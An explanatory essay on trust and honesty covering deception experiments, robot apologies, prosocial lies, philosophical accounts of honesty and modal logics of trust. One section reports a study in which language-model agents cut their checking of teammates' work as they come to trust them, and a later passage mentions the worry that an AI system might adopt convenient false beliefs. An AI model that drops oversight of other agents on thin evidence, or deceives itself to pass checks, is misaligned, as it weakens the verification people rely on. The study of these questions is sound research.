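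Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". The experiment can't show that much, because trustworthy behaviour began only in round 3 and participants knew that round 7 was the last. The researchers based "never" on a curve that they fitted to the earlier rounds and extended indefinitely. Their projected earnings imply that, without a promise or an apology, about 89% of undeceived participants would eventually pass the money, against 52% of deceived ones, though the margin of error on that gap is wide. With both a promise and an apology, the projections are much closer, at about 86% and 73%. The results are good evidence that a lie slows the return of trust over several rounds, but weaker evidence that the damage is permanent.

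The deceived participants also passed more money in round 2, so more of them lost $6, while more of the others only learned that they would have lost it. Part of the lasting distrust may therefore be due to the loss and not the lie. However, participants who had passed money early and been cheated were generally quicker to trust again later, which counts against this explanation, though they may just have been more trusting to begin with.

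A deceived participant had seen the partner act selfishly twice and break their word twice. Someone who counted only the money would have ignored the broken word and treated all the groups alike. Four generous rounds are evidence that the partner is generous, but much weaker evidence that the partner keeps their word, especially as no further messages were allowed after round 3. A participant who judged the two separately might quite reasonably have stayed wary.

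### Apologies, denials and explanations

Earlier research had found that apologies help. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that most of it asked people to judge an imaginary wrongdoer, whereas their own participants had real money at stake. The apology they tested also expressed regret without offering an explanation or compensation, or mentioning the lies. In a 2004 experiment by Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks, participants judged a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Apologising worked better than denying the charge when the candidate was accused of incompetence, and denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. Someone who apologises for incompetence may well learn to do better, but apologising for dishonesty confirms a willingness to deceive, and the listener has to decide whether the apology itself is honest.

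Later studies disagree about how general this is. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) reports that result for a company accused of corruption. But in *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 participants, apology after an ethical failure repaired trust better than an excuse or a refusal because people found it more credible. Apology also had a drawback that worked against this repair.

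If denial can restore trust in a guilty company, trust may rise without the company becoming any more honest. If the company knows it is guilty, the denial that restores trust is a further dishonest act, and the company is less honest than before.

Researchers can use robots to study how trust is repaired when nobody has lied. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants worked with a robot on construction tasks. Their average trust was 65.3 before they worked with it, 76.5 after it delivered some material successfully and 57.0 after it failed. The robot then played an apology and displayed a sad face. Trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss, although the robot had done nothing in the meantime to improve its record. After a failure in a second task, trust recovered 38% of the loss following the same display. In *When Robots Say No*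 (2025), after a robot had broken people's trust, their average trust score recovered to 7.89 if it gave them an explanation and 6.21 if it didn't.

These gains may not survive repeated failure. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* cites work by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after a robot had failed people three times. This is to be expected if people keep count of failures, because an apology can change how they interpret one failure, but three are hard to see as bad luck.

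### Lies that help the listener

The liar in the 2006 experiment was also trying to take the participant's money. Most lies in laboratory studies are selfish in this way, so it is hard to tell whether the lying or the selfishness harms trust. Levine and Schweitzer (2015) separated the two effects in *Prosocial lies*.

In the basic set-up, a sender sees how a coin has landed and sends a message, true or false, about the result to a receiver, who has no other information and usually believes it. If the receiver guesses the result correctly, the sender earns $2 and the receiver nothing. If the receiver guesses wrong, the sender earns $1.75 and the receiver $1. A lie that the receiver believes therefore costs the sender 25 cents and earns the receiver $1. Participants playing the receiver later learned what the sender had known and whether the message was true, then played a single round of a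 trust game with the same sender. Of those whose sender had lied, 56% passed their money, compared with 32% of those whose sender had told the truth. The result was similar, 39% against 21%, when participants had only observed the sender dealing with somebody else, so they weren't just returning a favour.

The liars in these studies earned trust by being kind rather than by lying. The honest senders they were compared with had told a truth that left the receiver with nothing. In another study, Levine and Schweitzer reversed the payoffs for some senders, so that there were also helpful truths and selfish lies. About 47% of participants passed money to senders who had been generous and 25% to senders who had been selfish. Whether the sender had lied made almost no difference to passing money, although participants did say that they trusted liars somewhat less.

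The standard trust game asks whether you expect the other person to share money with you. It doesn't ask whether you believe what they say, so Levine and Schweitzer designed a game that does. They call it Rely-or-Verify. A red player tells a blue player whether the amount of money in a jar of coins is odd or even. The blue player can rely on this claim or pay to verify it. These are the payoffs:

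| Red's claim | Blue's choice | Red earns | Blue earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Rely | $0.75 | $1.50 |
| True | Verify | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| False | Rely | $1.50 | $0 |
| False | Verify | $0 | $1.00 |

Red does best by telling a lie that Blue believes, and worst by telling one that Blue checks. Blue gets $1 for certain by verifying, so relying earns more on average only if the claim is more than two-thirds likely to be true. If the players are perfectly rational and don't mind risk, Blue relies 40% of the time in equilibrium. In a pilot study, where participants knew nothing about Red, 31% relied.

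In the main study, 457 participants learned how another player had behaved in four rounds of the coin game. This player had either told four lies that helped the receivers or told the truth all four times at the receivers' expense. Each participant then played one of the two games with that player.

| Game | Trusted the player who told helpful lies | Trusted the honest player |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game (passed the money) | 57% | 40% |
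| Rely-or-Verify (relied on the claim) | 37% | 57% |

The same history raised one kind of trust and lowered another. Levine and Schweitzer call them benevolence-based trust, which depends on whether you think someone means you well, and integrity-based trust, which depends on whether you think they keep to principles such as honesty. Trust differed between the two games even though participants in both agreed about how honest the player had been. On a seven-point scale of deceptiveness, they gave the helpful liar an average of 5.8 and the honest player 1.8. Similarly, Amgoud and Demolombe's patient doubts her doctor's good news because she thinks he means well.

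The study shows damage to integrity-based trust only in comparison with an honest player. The share who relied on the helpful liar (37%) was not statistically different from the share who relied on a complete stranger in the pilot (31%). It seems that four truths earned trust in the player's word, while four kind lies earned none. This is a milder finding than saying that kind lies destroy trust. The study also had no player who was both honest and kind, presumably the person most people would like to deal with.

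Direct replications of this experiment and the 2006 one are hard to find, but other researchers have used the new game. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied how much subordinates trust a leader with whom they have cheated, using a repeated version of the game.

### AI agents that stop checking

Keren holds that trusting people means dropping your precautions against them. Chen measured something similar in language models in *Trust Between AI Agents* (June 2026). When several models work as a team, each can put effort into checking the others' work. Chen treats a drop in this checking as a sign of trust, but makes no claim about what the models believe.

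The models played a survival game in teams of four. Each agent solves one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escapes if any agent submits the password made up of all four answers. An agent can see which teammates have endorsed an answer to a puzzle, but not the answer itself. It can pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it itself. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if nobody submits a password in a round, a random agent dies. Three of the agents in each team were copies of the model being tested. The fourth, called D, followed a script, so Chen could control when it was right or wrong.

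Some models check more than others whatever their teammates are like, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. Without memory, Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks a game. With memory, and with D always right, it made 1.3. GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also cut their checking by more than half, but GPT-5.4-mini cut it only a little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all, from 6.2 to 5.7. When D got two answers wrong after three good games, Opus checked more, averaging 2.5 checks over the games in which D was right, and so did Sonnet.

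The models differed in which teammates they checked most. After D failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% when it had no memory. Opus and Sonnet kept dividing their checks much as before, so most of their checks went to teammates who had made no mistakes.

Chen then compared two schedules with the same number of failures. D was wrong in games 1 and 2 in one schedule, and in games 1 and 5 in the other. Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at D when the failures came together and 24% when they were spread out. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen argues that an agent that only counted evidence wouldn't behave this way, and suggests that the models carry their trust from game to game as a compressed story, in which two failures mean "D is unreliable" only when they come in a row.

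We can use the Beta model to check this argument. Averaged over the games that Chen counted, an agent that starts from Beta(1, 1) and knows about every right and wrong answer D has given would estimate D's reliability at 0.58 with the failures clustered and 0.61 with them spread out. Counting therefore predicts slightly more suspicion of the clustered failures, because they leave D with a worse record in the early games, but the predicted difference is much smaller than the one in Sonnet's behaviour. Discounting doesn't explain that difference either. From game 6 onwards, it should make the spread-out failures count for more, since one of them is more recent.

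The two Claude models changed whom they checked but not how often. Opus made about 2.2 or 2.3 checks a game under both schedules, and Sonnet made 2.1. Chen defines trust at the outset as the amount of checking an agent leaves out. By that definition, each model trusted its team equally under both schedules, and only the share of its checks that went to D changed.

The timing of the failures mattered too. Whether D failed in games 1 and 2 or in games 4 and 5, it had six right answers and two wrong ones by the ninth game. In the last three games, Opus aimed 55% of its checks at D if the failures had come at the start and 39% if they had come after three good games, as if the good start still counted in D's favor. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead checked D more after later failures than after early ones (92% against 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% against 21% for Gemini). Discounting would produce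 the pattern in GPT-5.1 and Gemini, because later failures would be discounted less, but it can't produce the one in Opus. Chen ran each schedule only ten times per model, so the contrast between the models may not be reliable.

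## What makes a speaker honest

The simplest account equates honesty with sincerity, so a speaker is honest as long as he says only what he believes. It rightly counts a speaker as honest when he says something false that he believes.

In Cardiff University's *Honesty and Radically Opposing Views* (2021), the philosopher Christian Miller gives the example of Samantha, a member of the Flat Earth Society. When a friend asks her what shape the Earth is, she says it is flat, as she believes. She is wrong, but Miller sees no failure of honesty. In a second version, she wants to keep her beliefs secret and says that the Earth is round, which is dishonest even though it is true.

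Some readers objected that Samantha must be ignoring the evidence, and so lying to herself. Miller separates how someone reports a belief from how they formed it. In *Can We Be Honest?* (2026), an interview in Miller's Book Review, he describes a man who ignores the needle marks on his best friend's arms because he wants to believe the friend isn't using drugs. Miller calls this a failure of intellectual honesty. Someone with a very sheltered upbringing may hold an equally false belief without that failure.

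### Misleading truths

Sincerity is a less helpful test of honesty when a true statement misleads. Mary's answer to John about Valentino's illness, for example, hid her date with Valentino the night before. In a much older story, St Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors rowed towards him and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered "Not far away" and rowed past them. Mary and Athanasius both said only what they believed, but they meant their listeners to believe something false.

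The philosopher Paul Grice explained in 1975 why such answers work. People in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires, a rule he called the Cooperative Principle. He divided it into four groups of maxims:

- Quality: don't say what you believe is false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
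- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

John asked whether Mary had seen Valentino that week. A reply about an illness is relevant only if it means no. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out that Athanasius satisfies Quality but breaks Quantity by telling his pursuers less than they need to know. Alternatively, he breaks Manner, because "not far away" can mean a mile or an arm's length.

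Few people would call Mary honest, but she and Athanasius could both count as honest under a narrow enough conception of honesty. The Uehiro Oxford Institute notes that such a conception might allow a speaker to mislead people with statements that are technically true. The philosopher Jennifer Saul holds that someone who misleads usually has the same motive as a liar and produces the same result, so if you have to deceive somebody, you may as well lie. Seana Shiffrin disagrees because she thinks lying does a distinctive wrong by damaging the means by which people tell each other things.

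Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, thinks both overlook a category between lying and deception in general. He asks what a speaker *expresses*, whether by saying it or by insinuating it. Suppose a woman wants people to think she grew up an orphan. She tells them that when she was two, her parents went to the top of their high-rise and jumped. In fact, they were jumping on a trampoline they kept on the roof. She never said they died, but she expressed it, and for Barber that is enough to make her dishonest.

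A speaker can avoid misleading people without telling them everything. In the interview, Miller describes a husband who says he was at the bar with the guys last night but leaves out that he went home with another woman afterwards. He is being dishonest if he says this to his wife, because she has a claim to know the rest, but not if he says it to a casual acquaintance at work and leaves out the rest because it is none of the man's business.

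### Miller and the facts as you see them

Miller wants an account of honesty that covers more than talk. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2022), he asks what lying, cheating, stealing, promise-breaking, misleading, hypocrisy, self-deception and bullshitting have in common. (Bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense, is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.) He answers that people who do these things intentionally distort the facts as they see them.

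Byerly (2022), in *Intellectual Honesty and Intellectual Transparency*, explains how people misrepresent things outside conversation. A cheat tries to make the other players think he is following the rules when he knows he isn't. A thief presents something as his own without believing that it is. Neither needs to plan the misrepresentation consciously, as long as he favours it at some level.

Miller, though, thinks being an honest person takes more than not distorting the facts. Colgrove's *Defending the Doctrine of the Mean Against Counterexamples* quotes his full definition, a reliable disposition "to not intentionally distort the facts as the agent sees them", primarily for good motives. Good motives include friendship, justice, care for others and a sense of duty, but not self-interest. A student who refrains from cheating only because she fears punishment has behaved honestly without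 having the virtue. Miller places her somewhere between honest and dishonest, and after reviewing experiments on lying and cheating, he thinks most people belong there too.

Byerly raises the problem of people who mislead by accident. Another husband might give his wife the same answer about the bar without realizing that she will take it as the whole story. He doesn't want to deceive her, so on Miller's definition he doesn't seem to fail in honesty, even though she ends up with the same false belief. Miller might reply that honest people also need practical wisdom, which includes choosing good means to their ends, but Byerly finds it unclear whether that covers skill in communicating. Miller offers only necessary conditions for honesty, so he could add one about skill. Still, it seems more natural to call the second husband clumsy than less honest.

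Another dispute is about people who say too much. Aristotle held that every moral virtue lies between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency, as courage lies between rashness and cowardice. In his 2021 book, Miller argued that honesty is an exception, because someone who overshares lacks tact, not honesty. Colgrove thinks honesty does have a vice of excess, and that the best place to look for it is in a person's concern not to distort the facts, which can be too strong as well as too weak. Miller has since moved towards Aristotle, at least in passing. In a 2026 interview, he said that oversharing and undersharing are both vicious ways of missing the mark. If he means this as a claim about honesty, his formula needs an addition, because a person may distort nothing and still be at fault for how much she says.

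### Whether honesty has to reach the truth

On Miller's account, a perfectly honest person could be wrong about nearly everything. His interviewer asked whether this replaces truth with sincerity. Miller was content with the result and gave the example of people thousands of years ago who honestly said that the Earth was flat.

Dougherty (2024), in *Honesty and the Truth*, agrees that they were honest, but thinks that the best kind of honesty requires more. His argument has three steps:

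1. A speaker is honest only if she intends to express the truth, so aiming at the truth is part of what makes an act honest.
2. When something has an aim of this built-in kind, the instances that achieve the aim are better instances than those that miss it.
3. So ideal honest acts express what is actually true, and an ideally honest person reliably does the same.

Dougherty draws a comparison with belief. To believe something is to aim at getting it right, and an ideal belief is a true one, although people have plenty of false beliefs.

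One objection to the first step is that honest speakers aim to express what they believe, whether or not it is true. Dougherty replies that speakers who aim to express what they believe also aim to say something true, because believing something is believing that it is true. Even someone who says "I believe Frida is innocent" is aiming to say something true about her own mind.

It also sounds strange to say that someone who makes an honest mistake falls short in honesty. People often say they were being completely honest and don't take it back when they turn out to be wrong. Dougherty answers that a completely honest person is as honest as she is currently able to be, while an ideally honest person is as honest as anyone can be. He draws a comparison with self-control. Someone who stays out of a shop because she knows she would buy unhealthy food there may be completely self-controlled, but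 a person with ideal self-control could go in and resist. He adds that people care about honesty largely because they want to learn about the world from each other, and a sincere falsehood doesn't help them do that.

The second step is the doubtful one. A generous act aims at helping someone, but if your cheque gets lost in the post, you were no less generous for sending it. Your act was less successful, which seems a different complaint. Similarly, if the heating element fails an hour after the seller tests the kettle, his statement that it works is no use to the buyer, but the problem is his credibility. Keeping that separate from his honesty is simpler, since a buyer may need to know which of the two was lacking.

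In practice, Dougherty and Miller would agree about whether most speakers are honest. Dougherty accepts that not distorting the facts as you see them may be enough to count as honest, and only denies that this gives a full understanding of honesty.

### Keeping the rules

Some dishonesty involves no pretence. If a man walks out of a shop carrying a television he hasn't paid for, in full view of the staff, it is hard to find a fact he is trying to distort. Miller could say that the man represents the television as his by carrying it off, but the thief may not care what anybody thinks.

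Nathan Howard and N. G. Laskowski argue from cases of brazen dishonesty and bullshit that lying is a poor model for dishonesty in general, and they prefer cheating at games as a model. Their 2026 paper *Honesty and Bad Faith* describes acting honestly as "pursuing an activity according to rules you’re entrusted to follow" (quoted in the University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy*, 2026). Making assertions, keeping promises and playing cards all have rules, and people take part in them under an unspoken agreement. You act honestly towards someone when, by following the rules, you vindicate the trust that this agreement entitles her to, and you act dishonestly when you violate that trust by culpably breaking the rules.

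The word "entitles" is important because people often trust each other to do things that they have no right to expect. Stairs (2024), in *Honesty and Trust*, explains an earlier version of the account with some examples. Bob, who is jealous of Carl and wants Alice's company, tells her that Carl will be away this weekend, though he doesn't believe it. People couldn't have a practice of asserting things unless they normally believed what they asserted, so Alice is entitled to suppose that Bob believes what he told her, and he has violated her trust. Carol shames Dave by telling the truth about him. He may have trusted her not to, but the rules of assertion don't entitle him to be spared embarrassment. Fran tells an acquaintance in the grocery store that she is "fine" despite a migraine, but the customs of small talk suspend the usual rule that people believe what they assert.

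Poker shows why the activity in question might matter. A player who bluffs intends to deceive the others. The bluff is dishonest as an assertion, but it is just what the game calls for as a move in poker. The players trust each other to play by the rules of poker, and stacking the deck violates that trust while bluffing doesn't.

In another of Howard and Laskowski's cases, a business has been falsifying its accounts and is about to be audited. The boss asks the accountant to lie to the auditors, and the accountant promises to, and does. The lie is honest towards the boss by the rules of promising, but dishonest towards the auditors by the rules of assertion. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues agree, and conclude that such cases are hard to explain if honesty is simply a property of a person or an act.

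They add a case with one set of rules and two listeners. Moritz, Kin and Bella often go climbing together, and Bella is always fifteen minutes late. Moritz announces that they will meet at 16.15. Kin, who has discussed the problem with him, understands that he means 16.30. Bella thinks he means 16.15, as Moritz intends. Moritz is honest with Kin and dishonest with Bella in the same sentence.

These examples don't all support the same conclusion. Miller can easily accept the climbing case, since Moritz distorts the facts for Bella and not for Kin, just as the husband misleads his wife and not his acquaintance. On any account, honesty depends on the audience to that extent. The accountant example is less persuasive, because many people would say that the accountant was loyal to the boss and dishonest to the auditors, and would see no honesty in the promise. The bluff is the best argument for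 bringing in rules, because the player means to mislead people, yet nobody at the table has grounds for complaint.

If honesty depends on rules, people with lax rules can be honest with little effort. Laskowski suggests that a politician who makes a campaign promise she knows she won't keep may not be dishonest, depending on what the public has come to accept. He says it would have been better to set stronger norms earlier. He also considers it a strength of the account that an act can be honest by one set of norms and dishonest by another. But the account has an uncomfortable implication: politicians could break so many promises that the public comes to accept it, and empty promises would then count as honest.

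People can also deceive each other about which rules are in force. *The Game You Are in* (Herzog, 2017) discusses people who exploit the norms about how open and alert to be. For example, a negotiator might chat like a friend so that you relax and tell him things you would never say in a negotiation. If he later claims that he followed the rules of negotiation, Howard and Laskowski can answer that he led you to rely on the rules of friendship. That seems right, but they must first look at what he was pretending, as Miller would, to know which rules apply.

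### Giving reasons for trust

In their November 2026 paper, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also link honesty to trust, but without the entitlement. They define an act as honest towards someone insofar as it gives her objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate with her in the activity they share. A dishonest act gives her objective reasons to distrust the agent. Like Howard and Laskowski, they adopt Hawley's account of trust.

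They offer three kinds of case that Howard and Laskowski's definitions don't fit:

- **Honesty beyond what anyone can demand.** Connor notices that a draft contract gives him 17% of his business partner's profits, although they had agreed on 16%, and he tells her. The footballers Robbie Fowler and Miroslav Klose won praise for correcting referees' mistakes in their own favour, which professional players have no duty to do.
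- **Dishonesty without blame.** Lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding is dishonest but fully justified. Howard and Laskowski require a *culpable* breach of the rules, so they can't call it dishonest.
- **Dishonesty towards oneself.** Howard and Laskowski say that someone who cheats at solitaire has given herself permission, and so violates no trust. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that she set out to play solitaire, not some looser game, and has given herself a reason not to trust herself.

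The footballers are a better example of the first point than Connor, since his partner could reasonably claim that the earlier agreement entitled her to hear about the mistake. On the second point, most people think that lying to a murderer needs a justification, even if an obvious one. It would need none if, as Howard and Laskowski could say, a murderer isn't entitled to a true answer. Miller thinks you are morally required to lie to a Nazi searching for the family in your basement, but describes this as compassion outweighing honesty, so the lie is still dishonest.

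Honesty also comes in degrees on the new account. Athanasius was less dishonest than a liar would have been, but giving his name would have been more honest, though unwise. In speech, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues equate honesty with following Grice's Cooperative Principle, to which they add a maxim called Consideration. Under this maxim, you shouldn't assert something if you have reason to think your listener, given what is at stake for her, wouldn't rely on it if she knew your evidence. Suppose Norma has read the weather report and believes it won't rain. She can honestly tell Bob so if he is deciding whether to take an umbrella. But if he is planning a hike that rain would make dangerous, a flat "it won't rain" is less than fully honest, even though her belief and evidence are the same.

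The purpose of a conversation also depends on the speaker's role. A teacher who rejects evolution may still teach it, because her job is to present what the scientific evidence supports. She says things she doesn't believe, but Nejati-Mehr and colleagues don't think this makes her dishonest as a teacher. She would be dishonest if she said the same things to a friend who wanted her own opinion. So on their account, honesty doesn't always require sincerity, and Mary's case shows that sincerity isn't enough to make a speaker honest.

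In one of their cases, a detective called Cooper wants to infiltrate a flat-earth society that gives new members a lie-detector test. He takes a pill that makes him temporarily believe that the Earth is flat, says so at the meeting, passes the test and learns the society's secrets. When he speaks he is as sincere as Samantha. His statement is honest when considered on its own, but dishonest as part of his plan to deceive the society. Evans and colleagues worry that an AI system might come to believe convenient falsehoods. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues use the same reasoning to reply that a fully honest agent wouldn't adopt a plan like Cooper's.

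The main problem with their definition is that it is too broad. A rower who pulls hard every morning gives his crewmates excellent reasons to trust him to cooperate in rowing, but people would call him dependable, not honest. Similarly, someone who rambles harmlessly in conversation breaks the maxims about brevity and order, so on this account he isn't fully honest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues count only intentional breaches as outright *dishonesty* in speech, so they wouldn't call the rambler dishonest. They also describe honesty as one kind of cooperative behaviour, but their definition doesn't identify which kind, whereas Miller's does, at least for speech.

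### An honest act that loses trust

If trust is the listener's attitude and honesty consists of giving or vindicating trust, honesty may seem to depend on the listener. Whether it does depends on what "trust" refers to in this definition of honesty.

Suppose the seller tells the buyer, without being asked, that the kettle sometimes trips the fuse. Another trader has just swindled the buyer, and she suspects that the seller is criticising the kettle to sell her a more expensive one. Her *actual trust* in him falls. Her false belief about his motives gives her a *subjective reason* to distrust him, but his warning gives her an *objective reason* to trust him. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues take this distinction from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, who explains objective reasons by imagining a fully informed bystander who wishes you well. Such a bystander would know why the seller mentioned the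 fuse, and would count the warning in his favour when advising the buyer.

*Entitlement*, by contrast, comes from the rules of the exchange. If the buyer asks whether the kettle has any faults, she is entitled to an honest answer, even if she has decided that all traders are liars and won't believe it.

An honest act can lose trust. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues give the example of a speaker who investigates something carefully and gives a true report, but the listener finds it so hard to believe that she concludes he is lying. A dishonest act can also gain trust. If John takes Mary's answer to mean that she hasn't seen Valentino, he may trust her more than before, though without good reason.

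Defining honesty through trust doesn't make it depend on whether anyone actually trusts the speaker. A glass is fragile because it would break easily if you dropped it, even if nobody ever does. Similarly, an act can be suitable for building trust even if the listener trusts nobody or never hears about it.

The definitions differ in what you need to know to call someone honest. For Miller, you mainly need to know what the speaker believed and what he meant to convey. For Howard and Laskowski, you also need to know what activity he was taking part in and its rules, and for Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, its purpose and sometimes the listener's stakes. These facts concern the situation as well as the speaker, but the listener can be mistaken about any of them.

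Nejati-Mehr and colleagues say the bystander would advise the buyer to trust an honest speaker because the act is evidence of his commitment to finding out the truth and sharing it with her. That commitment sounds very much like honesty. If so, the seller's honesty explains why she has a reason to trust him, rather than the other way around. They could reply that such a commitment explains only honest talk, while trust also explains why people use the same word for keeping promises and playing fair. That is an advantage if all these things do belong together. For speech alone, it is easier to define honesty by what the speaker believes and tries to convey, and to treat the listener's reasons for trust as a result.

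On either view, the listener may lack the facts that matter. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe Melanie, who plans to steal all of someone's money and prepares by helping that person and being cooperative in everything she says. Taken alone, each of these acts is a reason to trust her. The fully informed bystander would know about the plan and advise the victim not to trust her, but the victim knows only Melanie's good record.

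## The logic of trusting someone to be sincere

Someone who knows only Melanie's good record wrongly believes that she is honest. Logicians write facts like this as formulas so they can prove what does and doesn't follow from trusting a speaker. Philosophers dispute whether trust is a belief, but most logics of trust assume only that it affects what the truster believes.

The listener is i and the speaker is j. For example, i could be the buyer of the kettle, j the seller, and p the statement "the kettle works".

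- Bᵢ p means that i believes p, and Bⱼ p that j does.
- T p means that i trusts j about p.
- ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

So Bᵢ Bⱼ p means that the buyer believes the seller believes the kettle works. Logicians test such formulas with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. At each world, each person considers certain worlds possible and believes whatever is true in all of them. A person can have false beliefs because the world she is in may not be among those she considers possible.

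### Liau's axiom

Churn-Jung Liau presented an early logic of trust in *Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems* (2003). Its central axiom is:

Bᵢ(j told i that p) ∧ T p → Bᵢ p

One axiom is that if the buyer believes the seller told her the kettle works, and she trusts him about it, then she believes it works. Another is that she trusts him about it exactly when she believes she does. Trust is otherwise primitive, so a model lists, for each world, the claims about which one person trusts another.

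Pearce and Uridia object that i can trust j about p without believing that j believes p. Their countermodel has two worlds, s and t, and a group of other worlds, U. The claim p is true only in U, and i trusts j about p at every world. At both s and t, i and j consider only t possible. Since p is false at t, i believes at s that j believes p is false, yet she still trusts him about p. The model satisfies all of Liau's axioms.

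At s, however, i doesn't believe that j has told her p, so we need another, smaller model to see what happens once he has spoken. Suppose the kettle works in world 1 and not in world 2. Whichever world they are in, the buyer considers only world 1 possible and the seller only world 2. In both worlds he has told her that the kettle works, and she trusts him about it. She then believes that he told her so and that the kettle works, as Liau's axiom requires. But she also believes that he thinks it is broken, so she believes that he lied to her and happened to be right.

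This would be a strange way to trust someone's honesty, but Liau may have meant a different kind of trust. Leturc and Bonnet (2018), in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, interpret his T as trust in a speaker's reliability. Amgoud and Demolombe describe a case in which a patient can rely on a doctor's statement without trusting his sincerity. The doctor tells her that she has flu, but she thinks he is only passing on an assistant's diagnosis. She considers the assistant sincere and competent, and the doctor neither, so she can believe that she has flu without believing that the doctor believes it.

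### Sincerity and credibility

Robert Demolombe distinguished six kinds of trust using three conditions: j tells i that p, j believes p, and p is true. In each kind, i believes that if one of these conditions holds, another does too.

| i trusts j's … | i believes that … |
|---|---|
| Sincerity | if j tells her p, he believes it |
| Competence, or credibility | if j believes p, it is true |
| Validity | if j tells her p, it is true |
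| Cooperativity | if j believes p, he will tell her |
| Vigilance | if p is true, j believes it |
| Completeness | if p is true, j will tell her |

Trust in sincerity and competence gives trust in validity, and trust in vigilance and cooperativity gives trust in completeness. Trust in completeness lets people draw conclusions from a speaker's silence. If a guard's job is to report lift failures and the residents trust his completeness, they can conclude that the lift is working when they hear nothing from him.

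Pearce and Uridia leave the act of telling out of their formulas and consider three conditions that could link trust to belief:

- Sincerity: T p → Bᵢ Bⱼ p. If i trusts j about p, she believes that he believes p.
- Weak sincerity: T p → Bᵢ ¬Bⱼ ¬p. If i trusts j about p, she believes that he doesn't believe the opposite.
- Credibility: T p → Bᵢ(Bⱼ p → p). If i trusts j about p, she believes that p is true if he believes it.

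The two forms of sincerity differ in whether they allow a speaker to assert something he has no opinion about. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a paper on the logic of lying, distinguishes a liar, who announces p while believing it false, from a speaker who announces p while uncertain about it. A buyer who trusts the seller only in the weak sense has ruled out that the seller is lying about the kettle, but not that the seller has never plugged it in and doesn't know whether it works.

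The strong form implies the weak one only in a logic with an axiom called D, which states that people's beliefs are consistent. For example, someone who believes the kettle works doesn't also believe it is broken. Pearce and Uridia's basic logic of belief, KS, doesn't include D, so neither form implies the other. They therefore build one logic around each. Neither logic includes credibility, because they want to study trust in honesty separately.

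### From trust to belief

If trust includes both sincerity and credibility, the buyer who trusts the seller about the kettle must believe that it works:

1. T p. She trusts him about p.
2. Bᵢ Bⱼ p. By sincerity, she believes that he believes p.
3. Bᵢ(Bⱼ p → p). By credibility, she believes that if he believes p, then p is true.
4. Bᵢ Bⱼ p → Bᵢ p. This follows from step 3 by an axiom called K, which states that people believe the consequences of their beliefs.
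5. Bᵢ p. This follows from steps 2 and 4.

The buyer can trust the seller to be sincere without believing what he says. Suppose the only world she considers possible is one where the kettle is broken and the seller believes it works. She thinks he believes what he says, as sincerity requires, but she doesn't believe the kettle works.

Credibility isn't enough either. Suppose the only world she considers possible is one where the kettle is broken and the seller knows it. The condition "if he believes it works, it works" holds in that world, because he doesn't believe it works. So she can trust his judgement completely and still not believe the kettle works.

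Liau also defined a stricter *cautious trust*, which combines Demolombe's trust in sincerity with trust in competence. Pearce and Uridia object that even cautious trust doesn't imply that i believes j is honest. The implication fails in their countermodel only because i doesn't believe that j has told her p, and the sincerity condition applies only if he has. If she does believe he has told her p, cautious trust implies that she believes he believes p. Their objection therefore holds for Liau's basic notion of trust, but not for cautious trust in someone i believes has told her p.

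### Contradictions and chains

Leturc and Bonnet use the strong form of sincerity. In their logic, T p means that i trusts j's sincerity about something j has already said. They assume that people's beliefs are consistent, and that people are right about what they believe and whom they trust.

Suppose one mechanic says that the heating element is sound and another says that it isn't. The buyer can consistently trust both to be sincere and conclude that the first believes the element is sound and the second believes it isn't. In Liau's logic she couldn't trust both once she believed she had heard from them, because she would have to believe both that the element was sound and that it wasn't.

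She can't trust the same mechanic to be sincere about both p and ¬p. Leturc and Bonnet compare her to police officers who trust witnesses as long as they don't receive contradictory information. They make this a separate axiom, T p → ¬T ¬p, but it already follows from their other assumptions. If she trusts the mechanic to be sincere about p, she believes that he believes p. She takes his beliefs to be consistent, so she believes that he doesn't believe ¬p. Her own beliefs are consistent too, so she doesn't believe that he believes ¬p. She would have to believe this to trust him about ¬p, so she doesn't trust him about ¬p.

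Liau's logic allows you to trust someone on both p and ¬p, and one extension requires that if you trust them on one, you also trust them on the other. This makes sense before you ask a question. If you trust a mechanic to judge whether a kettle's element is sound, you trust his answer either way. In Leturc and Bonnet's logic, trust comes after the answer. Their rule is still too strict for a mechanic who changes his mind after taking the kettle apart. He may have been sincere both times, but their logic describes a single moment and can't represent the change.

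Trust in sincerity doesn't pass along a chain. Suppose Bob says that he trusts Carol's sincerity about the kettle, and Alice trusts Bob's sincerity in saying so. Leturc and Bonnet prove that Alice then believes that Bob believes that Carol believes the kettle works. But Bob may be sincere and mistaken. Alice can trust his sincerity without trusting Carol's if she thinks Carol knows the kettle is broken and has fooled him.

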